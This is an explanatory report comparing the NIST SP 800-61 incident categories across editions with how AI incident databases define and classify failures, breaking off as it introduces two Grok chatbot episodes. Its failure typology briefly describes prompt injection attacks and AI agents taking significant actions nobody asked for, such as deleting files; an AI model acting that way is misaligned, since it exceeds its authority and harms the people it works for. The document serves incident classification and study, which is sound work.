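# AI system failures and the NIST SP 800-61 incident categories: what a security incident taxonomy can and cannot capture

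## The NIST incident handling guide and its categories

NIST Special Publication 800-61 is the United States government's guide to handling computer security incidents, such as break-ins, virus infections, stolen laptops and attacks that knock a website offline. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, first published it in 2004 and revised it in 2008, 2012 and 2025. The guide covers how an organisation prepares for an incident, recognises it, decides how urgent it is, limits the damage and gets its systems running again.

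Organisations that run AI systems now also have to record failures specific to those systems. A model can leak private data, give harmful advice or take an action nobody asked for. The NIST incident categories are an obvious place to look for a way to sort such failures, but the lists have changed from edition to edition, and people who cite "the NIST categories" often have different ones in mind.

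### Who uses the guide, and for what

NIST writes the guide to help US federal agencies comply with the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, which requires them to have procedures for detecting, reporting and responding to security incidents. National security systems are handled separately. Companies, universities and other bodies may use the guide voluntarily. The first edition, *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Grance, Kent and Kim, 2004), replaced a 1991 NIST publication on setting up a response team. In the slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) describes the guide's original purpose as helping organisations build a new function.

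The early editions were for technical people: response teams, system and network administrators, security staff and chief information officers. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), is for most organisations, regardless of size or sector. It also assigns response roles to lawyers, press officers, personnel departments and senior managers.

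Categories in such a guide help incident handlers find the right procedure quickly. In the second edition of *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, Scarfone, Grance and Masone (2008) observe that handlers may be under great stress during an incident, and they want each organisation to decide beforehand what its team will do and how fast. Once a handler recognises a virus infection, they can follow the checklist for virus infections instead of working out a response from scratch.

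Three properties underlie the guide's account of what an incident can damage:

- **Confidentiality** means that information stays secret from people with no right to see it. A hospital clerk who looks up a neighbour's medical file breaches it.
- **Integrity** means that information stays unaltered unless someone entitled to change it does so. A pupil who gets into the school's records and raises a grade damages it.
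- **Availability** means that people can reach a system or its information when they need to. Customers lose it when attackers flood their bank's website with traffic and nobody can log in.

One incident can affect several of these. Nelson and colleagues give the example of an attacker who uses ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers, and also copies files from them. Locking the computers causes a loss of availability, and copying the files causes a loss of confidentiality. Damage can also occur without malice. A NIST practice guide on data integrity includes honest mistakes among the things that can alter or destroy critical data. Whether such a mistake counts as a security incident is harder to say and depends on the exact definition, which Grance and colleagues had already widened in 2004 to include violations of security policy.

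### The five types of 2004 and 2008

Grance and colleagues divided incidents into five types, and Scarfone and colleagues kept all five with only small changes of wording:

- **Denial of service**: an attack that blocks or impairs the authorised use of a network, system or application by exhausting its resources. In one of the guide's examples an attacker directs hundreds of hijacked workstations to bombard an organisation's network with requests.
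- **Malicious code**: a virus, worm, Trojan horse or other harmful program that infects a computer.
- **Unauthorised access**: a person gets into a network, system or body of data without permission, for instance by running a tool that exposes a server's password file.
- **Inappropriate usage**: a person breaks the organisation's rules on acceptable use. Sharing pirated software falls here, and so does threatening somebody by email.
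- **Multiple component**: a single incident that takes in two or more others.

The guide sorted incidents into types so that each could have its own chapter, with precautions, warning signs and a checklist. According to the guide, nobody can write step-by-step instructions for every possible incident, but an organisation can prepare in general for any incident and in detail for the common ones.

A team was to choose an incident's category by its "transmission mechanism", the means by which the trouble spread. If a virus installs a backdoor, a hidden way into the machine, and nobody has used it, the incident is malicious code because the virus is the only mechanism. Once an intruder comes in through the backdoor, there are two mechanisms and the incident is multiple component. Because Scarfone and colleagues classified incidents by mechanism, their scheme had no category for personal-data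 incidents. A team would file the exposure of personal records under whatever had caused it, such as a virus or the theft of a disk.

Neither document presented the five types as a taxonomy, a systematic classification of everything in a field. Grance and colleagues wrote that the security community had reached no consensus on which existing taxonomy was best, and that their list was merely meant to help frame the discussion. They noted that some taxonomies had a category for reconnaissance, such as scanning a network for weak points, while the NIST guide did not. It is therefore a little unfair to fault the five types for gaps that their authors expected.

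### The US-CERT reporting categories

That defence does not apply to the other list in the 2008 edition. Federal agencies had to report their incidents to a central office, which by 2008 was the United States Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT) in the Department of Homeland Security. The 2004 edition had only referred readers to the website of the office then in charge for its reporting requirements, but the 2008 edition included US-CERT's table of categories as an appendix. An interagency body had drawn up the categories, and in May 2007 the White House budget office directed all federal agencies to follow them. The categories were therefore compulsory for agencies, unlike the five types, which were advice, and most had a deadline.

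| Category | Name | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| CAT 0 | Exercise or test of network defences | None |
| CAT 1 | Unauthorised access | Within one hour |
| CAT 2 | Denial of service | Within two hours, if the attack is still going on and the agency cannot stop it |
| CAT 3 | Malicious code | Daily; within one hour if widespread in the agency |
| CAT 4 | Inappropriate usage | Weekly |
| CAT 5 | Scans, probes and attempted access | Monthly; within one hour if the system is classified |
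| CAT 6 | Investigation of an unconfirmed incident | None |

Four of US-CERT's category names match the guide's own types, which makes the two lists easy to confuse. But US-CERT also had categories for reconnaissance, drills and unconfirmed suspicions, and it had no "multiple component" category. Agencies were to report a compound incident under the original means of compromise. A virus whose backdoor had been used was therefore a multiple component incident under the types in the body of the guide, but CAT 3, malicious code, under the US-CERT list in the appendix.

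The choice of category determined how soon an agency had to report the break-in. An agency that filed it as unauthorised access had to report it to US-CERT within one hour, but one that filed it as malicious code could wait for the daily report unless the incident was widespread. A footnote to the table gave agencies one hour to report any incident that compromised personal data, whatever its category, so the scheme did take account of harm to the people whose data an agency held.

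### Attack vectors and impact factors in 2012

The third edition of the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012) dropped both lists, the old incident categories and the federal reporting categories. It replaced them with two separate schemes, one for sorting incidents and one for ranking them. *Federal Incident Reporting Requirements & Handling Guidelines* (Millar, 2012), a set of slides for federal agencies by one of the co-authors, reproduces the change log that records both removals.

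The sorting is by attack vector, the route by which an incident came about:

- **External or removable media**: an attack from a flash drive, a disc or a device plugged into the computer.
- **Attrition**: an attack by brute force, such as flooding a service with traffic.
- **Web**: an attack from a website or a web-based application.
- **Email**: an attack through a message or its attachment.
- **Impersonation**: an attack in which something hostile passes for something trusted, for instance a rogue wireless access point.
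- **Improper usage**: a breach of the acceptable-use rules by an authorised user, where none of the routes above applies.
- **Loss or theft of equipment**: a missing laptop, smartphone or storage device.
- **Other**: an attack that fits nowhere else.

Even the list of attack vectors has two versions. The executive summary by Cichonski and colleagues omits impersonation, as does Radack's (2012) official bulletin announcing the edition, *Revised Guide Helps Organizations Handle Security-Related Incidents*, but Millar includes it. A writer who refers to "the seven NIST attack vectors" may have read only the summary.

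The new list went further than the old one in sorting incidents by how the attack arrives. It dropped "malicious code" as a type, so a virus in an attachment now belongs under email and the same virus on a flash drive belongs under removable media. A flood of traffic moved from denial of service to attrition, and "unauthorised access" was split up according to how the intruder got in. Only the old category for misuse by insiders survived more or less whole, under a slightly different name. The new categories help a handler see what to close, but they give much less information about how the incident affected anyone.

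The 2012 guide ranks incidents by three impact factors, each with a short scale of levels. Functional impact concerns the services the organisation can no longer provide, information impact concerns what happened to its data, and recoverability concerns the time and resources that recovery will take. In 2008, Scarfone and colleagues ranked incidents by how critical the affected machine or data was and how serious the technical effect was, so an intruder with full control of a public web server outranked the destruction of data on one employee's workstation. They also wanted to gauge the effect on the organisation's business, but had to infer it from the technical facts, whereas the 2012 factors rate it directly.

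Cichonski and colleagues repeated the old caution that their categories were "not intended to provide definitive classification", and meant them as a basis for organisations' more specific procedures. The new guide dropped the US-CERT categories, but Millar told agencies in 2012 that the federal reporting rules would stay the same for the time being, while US-CERT drafted new ones to match the vectors and impact factors. Agencies therefore used the new guide with the old reporting form, which helps to explain why the CAT numbers stayed in use.

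### The 2025 edition has no fixed list

Nelson and colleagues replaced the entire text and dropped the list of attack vectors. Their only recommendation on sorting incidents is to review each one in enough detail to help categorise it by type, "e.g., data breach, ransomware, account takeover, denial of service". Those four are examples, so an organisation that wants a full list has to write one, define its terms and attach its own procedures.

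The examples do not follow one principle, either. A data breach is a result, ransomware is a tool, an account takeover is a form of access, and denial of service is an effect on users. An attacker could take over an account, use it to plant ransomware and cause a data breach, and the guide has no rule for choosing among the three labels. The 2008 edition had a rule, which excluded "data breach" as a type. This looseness may do no harm within an organisation, because staff recognise everyday names, but it makes the labels a poor basis for comparing one organisation's records with another's.

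Nelson and colleagues keep more of the three impact factors than of the vectors. Their examples of factors for setting priorities include functional impact, data impact and recoverability, as well as the importance of the affected asset, the stage the activity has reached and what the team knows about the attacker. As with the types, they leave the final selection to the organisation.

The word "category" has another meaning in the guide's 2025 edition, which follows version 2.0 of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. The framework, first published in 2014, is a general catalogue of the results that a security programme should achieve. It is divided into Functions, then Categories, then Subcategories, an arrangement that Nelson and colleagues call "a common taxonomy". These Categories, such as "Incident Analysis", classify security work rather than incidents.

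Confusion between editions is common and appears even in professional listings. ND-ISAC's *NIST SP 800-61 Rev 3*, an entry on the website of an information-sharing group for the US defence industry, combines the number of the 2025 edition with the title of the 2012 one. The difference matters to readers looking for incident categories, because the eight vectors in the 2012 edition are the guide's last fixed list of incident types.

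### From four phases to six functions

The guide also divides incident handling into stages, and its first three editions share a life cycle of four phases. These phases apply, for example, when a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spreads through shared folders in an office.

In the *preparation* phase, before the worm arrives, the organisation trains a team, buys its tools and tries to keep incidents few by patching software and restricting access. In *detection and analysis*, the team receives antivirus alerts or complaints from staff and has to establish whether there is an incident and how far it has spread. In *containment, eradication and recovery*, the team disconnects the infected machines from the network, removes the worm and restores normal operation. Radack notes that this phase often loops back to detection, because the team has to check whether more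 machines have been infected. In *post-incident activity*, the organisation writes a report on the cause and cost, holds a meeting on what to do better, and uses the results to prepare for future incidents.

The 2025 edition replaces this circle with the six Functions of the Cybersecurity Framework. They are Govern (setting strategy and policy), Identify (understanding the organisation's current risks), Protect (putting safeguards in place), Detect (finding and analysing possible attacks), Respond (acting on an incident) and Recover (restoring what the incident damaged). Nelson and colleagues match the old phases to the new Functions as follows.

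| Phase in the 2012 edition | Functions in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern; Identify (all Categories); Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect; Identify (Improvement Category) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond; Recover; Identify (Improvement Category) |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement Category) |

Improvement, a Category within Identify, appears in every row. Learning from incidents used to be the last phase, but it now happens alongside all the others. Unlike the old circular model, the new one limits incident response to Detect, Respond and Recover. Govern, Identify and Protect are broader risk management activities that also support incident response.

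One of NIST's two main reasons for the rewrite was upkeep. The details of incident response change so often, and differ so much between technologies and organisations, that Nelson and colleagues no longer think it feasible to maintain them in a single static document. NIST had explained this a year earlier, while the edition was still a draft, on its project page *Incident Response* (2024). It now keeps links to practical resources online, where it can update them without a new edition. This also explains why the new edition has no list of incident types. The old categories existed to organise detailed handling advice, so they had little use once that advice moved elsewhere.

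The other reason was that incidents had changed. Nelson and colleagues write that when the circular model was new, incidents were relatively rare and narrow in scope, and a separate team could usually resolve one in a day or two. Now they are frequent and do far more damage, and recovery often takes weeks or months.

The phrase "relatively rare" is open to some doubt. Grance and colleagues cited more than 114,000 incidents reported to a single coordination centre in the first nine months of 2003, and by 2012 Cichonski and colleagues were already describing attacks as more numerous and more damaging. The phrase may be true of any one organisation's experience. The point about long recoveries is stronger, because a team that waits until the end of a three-month recovery to discuss its lessons will probably face another incident before then. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to use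 whichever life cycle suits them best, so a team can still work through the four phases of 2012 and be consistent with the current guide.

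## How AI incident databases define and sort failures

AI incident databases collect cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. They let people learn from problems elsewhere, whereas the NIST guide helps incident handlers deal with problems on their own organisation's computers. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists system architects, product developers, public relations managers, researchers and the general public among its users. The people who build these databases must decide what counts as an incident, usually without access to the system that failed.

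### How a record gets into the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began as a spreadsheet in 2018 and held 6,173 reports in May 2026. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs it. McGregor (2026), the database's executive director, explained the choice of the word "incident" in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk he gave to a NIST workshop. He said that "accident", "failure" and "malfunction" exclude intentional harm, that "vulnerability" and "hazard" do not describe events, and that "crash" and "misuse" are too narrow.

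Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its staff encourage people to do so when in doubt, but a few people submit most of the reports. Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, has 3,336 reports on the database's leaderboard, while all anonymous submitters together have 934. Atherton and McGregor are also the only two incident editors on the staff list, so the choice of cases depends a good deal on what a very small team comes across.

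*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how editors add incidents to the database. An editor first files the source as a report, with its title, author, date, web address and full text, and then searches the existing records for the same event. The editor adds the report to the matching record if there is one, and otherwise opens a new incident, dates it, and writes a title and a neutral description of about 500 characters. Four more fields list the developer, the deployer, the harmed or nearly harmed party and the systems involved. Classification is a separate task, shared by people and language models.

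A report is a source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a recall notice. An incident is the editors' summary of one event, and it can have any number of reports. If a local newspaper writes that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the database adds a second report to the same incident. A tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses about 1,600 of the database's incidents, which suggests that the 6,173 reports average roughly four per incident.

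Before opening an incident, the editor must decide whether there is a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a contribution by that system to the harm, actual harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If a company's AI programme exposes staff records because of ordinary faulty access controls, the case fails this test because no AI component caused the exposure. An invented legal citation fails the harm criterion if a lawyer catches it in a private draft, but meets it if the citation appears in a court filing.

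The database's editors record public allegations without investigating them, so an entry does not establish that the allegation is true. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news to be overrepresented, and they warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson adds that most incidents of harm from AI never reach a database.

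### Who reports, and who can read the result

Four other collections work differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. AIAAIC is a repository of "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". The MIT AI Incident Tracker reclassifies the AIID's records. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, runs an incident-sharing scheme alongside ATLAS, its knowledge base of threats to AI systems.

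| Collection | Who supplies the cases | Evidence | What readers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, subject to review by editors | News articles, court filings, official notices, some social media posts | Incident summaries, sources and classifications, open to all |
| OECD monitor | Software that gathers news automatically | News articles | Incidents and hazards with machine-written summaries, open to all |
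| AIAAIC | A small non-profit or volunteer team maintains the repository | Publicly reported cases | Entries with basic structured information, open to all |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database | The reports in that database | Charts and machine-made classifications, open to all |
| MITRE's ATLAS incident sharing | Anyone | The submitter's account of the affected system, its users, the attacker and how the incident came to light | Anonymised data, for trusted contributors only |

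The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that runs almost entirely without people. A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same occurrence into "events", and passes on the events that concern AI. A small language model discards what looks irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. If two out of three articles are labelled hazards, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard. Whether the monitor records harm as having happened can therefore depend on how most of the articles described the event.

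The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that its software will probably record later coverage of the same event as a separate one. A lawsuit six months later could therefore appear as a new case, whereas the AIID's editors would add it to the original incident. The OECD does not check the accuracy of the articles, and it has been developing an open submission process to supplement them.

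AIAAIC is the hardest of the five to compare with the others. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) found that its totals differed substantially from the AIID's, although both rose steeply. They attributed the difference to the databases' definitions and methods of collecting cases. The harm classification in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) grew out of the AIAAIC project. Its developers tested it with crowdsourced annotators and intended it for campaigners, teachers and the general public as well as policymakers and product teams. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) value AIAAIC for covering harms that technical schemes often miss, such as those to people who never used the system, but find it short on technical detail.

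MITRE's scheme is the closest to ordinary security practice. MITRE (2024) built its submission format on STIX, a standard for exchanging information about cyber threats, and compares the scheme to CVE, the public list of known software vulnerabilities that it also operates. The organisation that suffered an incident can submit it, and may know things no journalist could find out. To encourage such submissions, MITRE considers each submitter's organisation for membership of the trusted group that receives the anonymised data. People outside that group cannot study the cases. The format has a place for an attacker, but MITRE (2025) planned to share information about failures as well as attacks.

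The AIID gives the public some first-hand evidence. Its editors prefer primary documents such as company disclosures and court filings, but the database depends on what companies, courts and regulators happen to publish. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposes a mandatory repository under federal oversight, partly because second-hand accounts are weak evidence of why a system failed.

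### Incident, hazard and serious incident

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the AIID's short definition of an incident: "An alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." The paper calls this definition "eventy" because a risk must become an event to qualify. Two years after launch, the database had a backlog of submissions that described dangers but no event, and the editors created a separate class for them, the "issue". If a paper shows that a type of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack, that vulnerability is an issue. It becomes an incident once someone uses the attack and causes harm or near harm.

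The OECD's definition is longer. For Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of one of four kinds:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
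- violations of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". A serious AI incident involves a death, serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, or a serious form of the other harms. Perset and Aranda worded this definition to align with the one in the draft of the European Union's AI Act. They rank an AI disaster, which may exceed a community's capacity to cope, above a serious incident.

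Hoffmann and Frase, who wrote their framework for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, use a third vocabulary. The same situation can therefore have three names:

| Situation | AI Incident Database | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm occurred | Incident | Incident | Harm event |
| Harm very nearly occurred | Incident | Hazard | Harm near-miss, a kind of harm issue |
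| Harm could occur but has not | Issue | Hazard | Harm issue |
| Somebody died | Incident, with no higher tier | Serious incident | Harm event |

The AIID and the OECD differ mainly on near misses. If a factory robot starts to swing dangerously and a worker cuts the power in time, the AIID's editors would record an incident, and the OECD would record a hazard. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, the AIID's editors would usually record no incident, because Atherton and McGregor count a near miss only when something outside the system prevented the harm.

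The AIID has no "serious" tier, so a corrected court filing and a fatal crash have the same status. This is reasonable for an archive, since an editor working from a news story only has to decide whether harm occurred, not how bad it was. But it makes the number of incidents a poor measure of the amount of harm.

The definitions also differ on small harms that accumulate. Perset and Aranda included the words "series of events" in theirs so that many minor incidents could add up to a serious one. Atherton and McGregor accept a continuing episode as an incident if someone can trace particular decisions or transactions. They class a statistical disparity with no identifiable events behind it as an issue rather than an incident.

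Despite these differences, every definition in the table starts from harm to someone or something. The OECD article introducing its definitions, *Name it to tame it*, has the heading "AI incidents start with harm". Confidentiality, integrity and availability, by contrast, describe the state of information and systems. A chatbot outage that affects thousands of people is a loss of availability, but Atherton and McGregor exclude it unless it has a serious consequence, such as an interruption to emergency care.

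### The CSET harm taxonomy

The AI Incident Database (AIID) applies three classification schemes to its records. According to its *List of taxonomies*, the people who contributed each scheme are responsible for it, so the database has no single official way of sorting failures.

The CSET harm taxonomy, the most detailed, defines an AI harm by four elements: an entity that suffered, a harm event or issue, a direct link to the behaviour of a system, and a system that counts as AI. Hoffmann and Frase also divide harm into tangible harm, which others can observe and verify, and intangible harm, which they cannot observe directly. In one of their examples, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud based on a model's output. The families' debts were tangible harm, and the model's disproportionate flagging of immigrants was intangible harm.

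The fields on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page fall into these groups:

| Fields | What the annotator records |
|---|---|
| Setting | Whether the system could affect physical objects, was in entertainment, or was on sale or in use; whether the case was a study of data, or a test by developers or users in controlled or real conditions |
| Tangible harm | Whether loss, damage or injury occurred or was imminent; whether an AI system was directly linked to it; whether an identifiable entity suffered; numbers of dead and injured |
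| Intangible harm | Effects on access to public services, on civil or human rights, and on minors; harmful content; unequal treatment by race, sex, disability and similar characteristics |
| Circumstances | Date, place, industry, public or private sector, critical infrastructure, unusual operating conditions |
| Autonomy | Whether the system acted alone, acted under a human who could override it, or only advised a human who decided |
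| Intent | Whether somebody designed or deployed the system to do harm, and whether the harm was the expected one |
| Technology | The system's task, methods and input data, any physical machine it was part of, and any other AI it was interacting with |

Two annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues reviewed the results. Only 59 of the 82 information and communication sector incidents in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* met CSET's strict definition of AI harm. The process was slow, with nearly 300 incidents annotated between June 2022 and June 2024. CSET then stopped, so its labels do not cover the failures of more recent systems.

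### Goals, Methods and Failures

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) concerns the technical cause of an incident. An annotator records what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically. News reports seldom include the technology or the technical failure, so each of the three fields has two versions, "known" for labels that are almost certain and "potential" for labels that are probable. The annotator also attaches the passage of the report that supports the label, and may add a comment giving reasons.

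On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known goals are autonomous driving, with 37 incidents, and face recognition, with 24. The most common known technical failure is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents, in which a system performs poorly in conditions unlike those it was trained on. "Unsafe exposure or access" is next with 47, and "distributional bias", a skew in the data or the results, has 39.

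Separating known from potential labels is a sensible way to handle thin evidence, and security teams might well do the same in the early hours of an investigation. But a "known" cause here is an expert's inference from a public report, made without the system logs that an incident handler would examine.

### Cause, intent and timing

The third scheme comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from earlier literature. Its causal part has three fields, and a language model fills them in. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives these totals for 988 incidents:

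| Field | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The main cause | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | Whether the risk arose before or after the system went into use | After 958, before 22, other 8 |

The timing field separates very little, since 97 per cent of the incidents fall under one option. A database of real-world harm will contain few cases from before release. The intent field needs careful interpretation. The totals imply that at least 127 incidents carry both "AI" and "intentional", because 699 and 416 add up to 127 more than 988. The scheme counts an AI that somebody programmed to deceive people as an intentional risk, so the "intentional" label does not prove that there was an attacker, let alone that the AI meant harm.

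A second part of the scheme assigns each incident to one of seven risk domains, such as misinformation or malicious use, and then to a narrower subdomain. The largest subdomain is "lack of capability or robustness", with 253 incidents, ahead of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation with 193. Only a minority of incidents fall in the domain that includes security.

The MIT tracker applies the same classification to the larger set of 1,600 incidents and adds severity ratings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* advises readers to treat its patterns as indicative, since reporting is voluntary and there has been no full validation. On the tracker's timeline, the initiative attributes about half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images.

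The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm scored 0.31, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models did at least as well when the researchers compared them with the reviewers' agreed answers, but matching such a low score is only a modest achievement. Although the sample is very small, the study suggests that much of the uncertainty comes from the reports and the categories, and that a better classifier would not remove it.

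### Eight failure types

None of the three schemes has a field for the attacker's route or the effort needed for recovery, both of which an incident handler using the 2012 NIST edition would record. McGregor's own division is closer to a security team's view. He divides incidents into security incidents, where the AI system is the target; misuse, where someone intends harm; and accidents and failures, where no one does. But the last group includes a car crash, a biased hiring tool and a leak of medical records, and the NIST categories may fit those three very differently.

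The rest of this comparison uses its own grouping of failures into the eight types below. They draw on the distinctions above, but no database sorts its records this way. Some cases belong to two types. For example, McGregor points out that misuse becomes a security incident when a user gets something from a hosted model that the model is not supposed to provide.

- **Attack on the AI system**: someone manipulates, steals or breaks into the system itself, for instance by prompt injection, which means placing text in its input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions.
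- **Misuse by a user**: someone uses a working AI system to harm others, as when a fraudster clones a voice.
- **False or harmful output**: the system produces wrong or dangerous material, and someone suffers because of it.
- **Discriminatory decision**: the system treats people worse because of their race, sex, disability or a similar characteristic.
- **Physical accident**: a vehicle, robot or other machine under AI control injures someone or damages property.
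- **Leak of private data without an attacker**: the system reveals confidential information to people with no right to see it, although nobody broke in.
- **Uninstructed action by an agent**: an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps using tools and accounts, does something significant that nobody asked for, such as deleting files.
- **Harm that builds up over many small decisions**: each price, ranking or refusal looks minor, but together they do serious damage.

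## When an AI failure counts as a security incident

The advice in NIST SP 800-61 (Nelson et al.) applies to incidents, which are only some of the things that go wrong on a computer. The guide uses four categories, each narrower than the last: events, adverse events, adverse cybersecurity events and incidents. Most of the failures in AI incident databases are clearly adverse events but are hard to classify as adverse cybersecurity events.

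### From event to incident

NIST SP 800-61 defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as an application responding to a transaction request. A chatbot answering a question is similar, so almost any single AI output is an event. Harm that builds up over many outputs is harder to classify. Each of a lender's thousands of small refusals is an event, but the pattern in them appears only when an analyst looks at them together.

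An adverse event is any event with a negative consequence, whatever its cause. Natural disasters and power failures count, as do attacks. Nelson and colleagues do not specify who must suffer the consequence. If a hospital's chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose of a medicine, that is an adverse event, even if every computer in the hospital is working normally.

The third step excludes the chatbot's mistake. The guide by Nelson and colleagues "addresses only adverse cybersecurity events", which its glossary defines as events with a potentially negative impact on cybersecurity. The glossary does not define cybersecurity itself, so a reader has to judge that impact by confidentiality, integrity and availability. The wrong dose did not expose or alter any records or keep anyone out of a system.

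In the last step, someone on the security team declares an incident once an event meets the organisation's own criteria. NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3 (Nelson et al., 2025) lets the team base this decision on the "known and assumed characteristics" of the activity, so it need not wait until it is sure of the cause. Revision 2 (Cichonski et al., 2012) lists an "organization-specific definition" of an incident among the first things to settle when setting up a team.

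A hospital could therefore include dangerous chatbot advice in its definition of an incident and still follow the guide. This flexibility is the best defence of the NIST scheme against the complaint that it leaves out AI failures, since a hospital knows better than NIST what its security team can usefully handle. But a second hospital might exclude such advice, and the same mistake would then count as an incident at only one of them, so anyone who wants to compare organisations needs the default definition.

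### The jeopardy test and the violation test

Nelson and colleagues take their default definition from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. An occurrence can meet it in either of two ways. The Act has no names for them, but they are easier to follow with labels:

- **The jeopardy test**: the occurrence "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system.
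- **The violation test**: the occurrence is a violation, or an imminent threat of a violation, of law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

The jeopardy test does not require harm to anyone or mention an attacker. A support chatbot that shows one customer another customer's address has jeopardised confidentiality, although nobody broke in. A model that invents a court case has not jeopardised integrity if it leaves every file unchanged, because integrity protects information against improper changes and does not guarantee that new information is true. A hiring model that marks down women also leaves the employer's data intact.

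The word "imminently" means the definition covers some near misses, but only some. Cichonski and colleagues explained in a footnote that an organisation needs a factual basis for believing that a specific incident is about to happen, such as a software vendor's warning about fast-spreading malware. A general worry that someone may one day trick the company's chatbot would not qualify.

"Without lawful authority" is the hardest phrase to apply. It makes sense only when whoever caused the event could have had authority, as a clerk, an administrator or an intruder could. Without that limit, the phrase would also cover a flood in the server room. An AI agent is an awkward case because it acts with permissions that a person gave it but cannot itself hold legal authority.

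The violation test is very broad if read literally. The word "security" qualifies the policies and procedures but not "law", so a chatbot that libels a local mayor, a hiring model that breaks employment law and a robotaxi that runs a red light would all be cybersecurity incidents. Someone who wanted the guide to cover AI harms could rely on the statute's wording alone.

Several other passages count against that reading. The sentence just before the definition limits the guide to adverse cybersecurity events. The 2012 definition by Cichonski and colleagues did not mention law and covered only violations of computer security policies, acceptable use policies and standard security practices. Nelson and colleagues also advise organisations to let other kinds of risk inform their decisions about incidents, "not just cybersecurity risks in isolation", and they list AI as one of those other kinds.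 They would have little reason to list it separately if every unlawful AI output were already a cybersecurity incident. That reading would also make an accountant's false tax return a cybersecurity incident because the accountant used a spreadsheet, which is too broad to be useful to a security team.

The most reasonable reading of the guide is that an incident needs some connection with security but does not need an attacker. All seven of the guide's examples involve an attacker, from ransomware to the takeover of a software vendor, but they are only examples. One of the four in the 2012 edition had no attacker: a user exposes sensitive information through a file-sharing service. The 2025 glossary also describes a vulnerability as a weakness that an actor or event may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger", resulting in a security incident.

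Harm that has little to do with data can still count as an incident if someone violates an acceptable use policy in causing it. The 2004 edition counted threatening somebody by email as inappropriate usage, so an employee who gets the company's chatbot to write threats to a colleague has caused an incident. If the chatbot produced the same threats unprompted, they would not count as an incident on this ground, because acceptable use policies apply to people.

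Applied to the eight failure types, the tests give these results:

| Failure type | Jeopardy test | Violation test, security and acceptable use only | Violation test, any law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse by a user | If it endangers data or systems | If the provider or employer forbids it | If it is illegal |
| False or harmful output | No | Rarely | If it is, for example, libellous |
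| Discriminatory decision | No | No | Where discrimination law applies |
| Physical accident | Rarely | No | If it breaks, for example, traffic law |
| Leak without an attacker | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Uninstructed action by an agent | Depends on the action and the agent's authority | Depends on the organisation's rules | Depends on the action |
| Harm that builds up | No | No | Possibly, though no single occurrence may be illegal |

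The broad reading would cover nearly every type of failure, as the last column shows, but whether a failure counted as an incident would then depend on the country. The same hiring model could cause a cybersecurity incident in one jurisdiction and none in another, even if the software and its effects on applicants were the same.

### Two Grok episodes

On the narrower reading, two failures can look alike from outside even though only one counts as a security incident. xAI runs a chatbot called Grok on the social network X, where people tag its account and it replies in public. Like other chatbots, Grok works from a system prompt, the instructions a company gives its model before any conversation starts.

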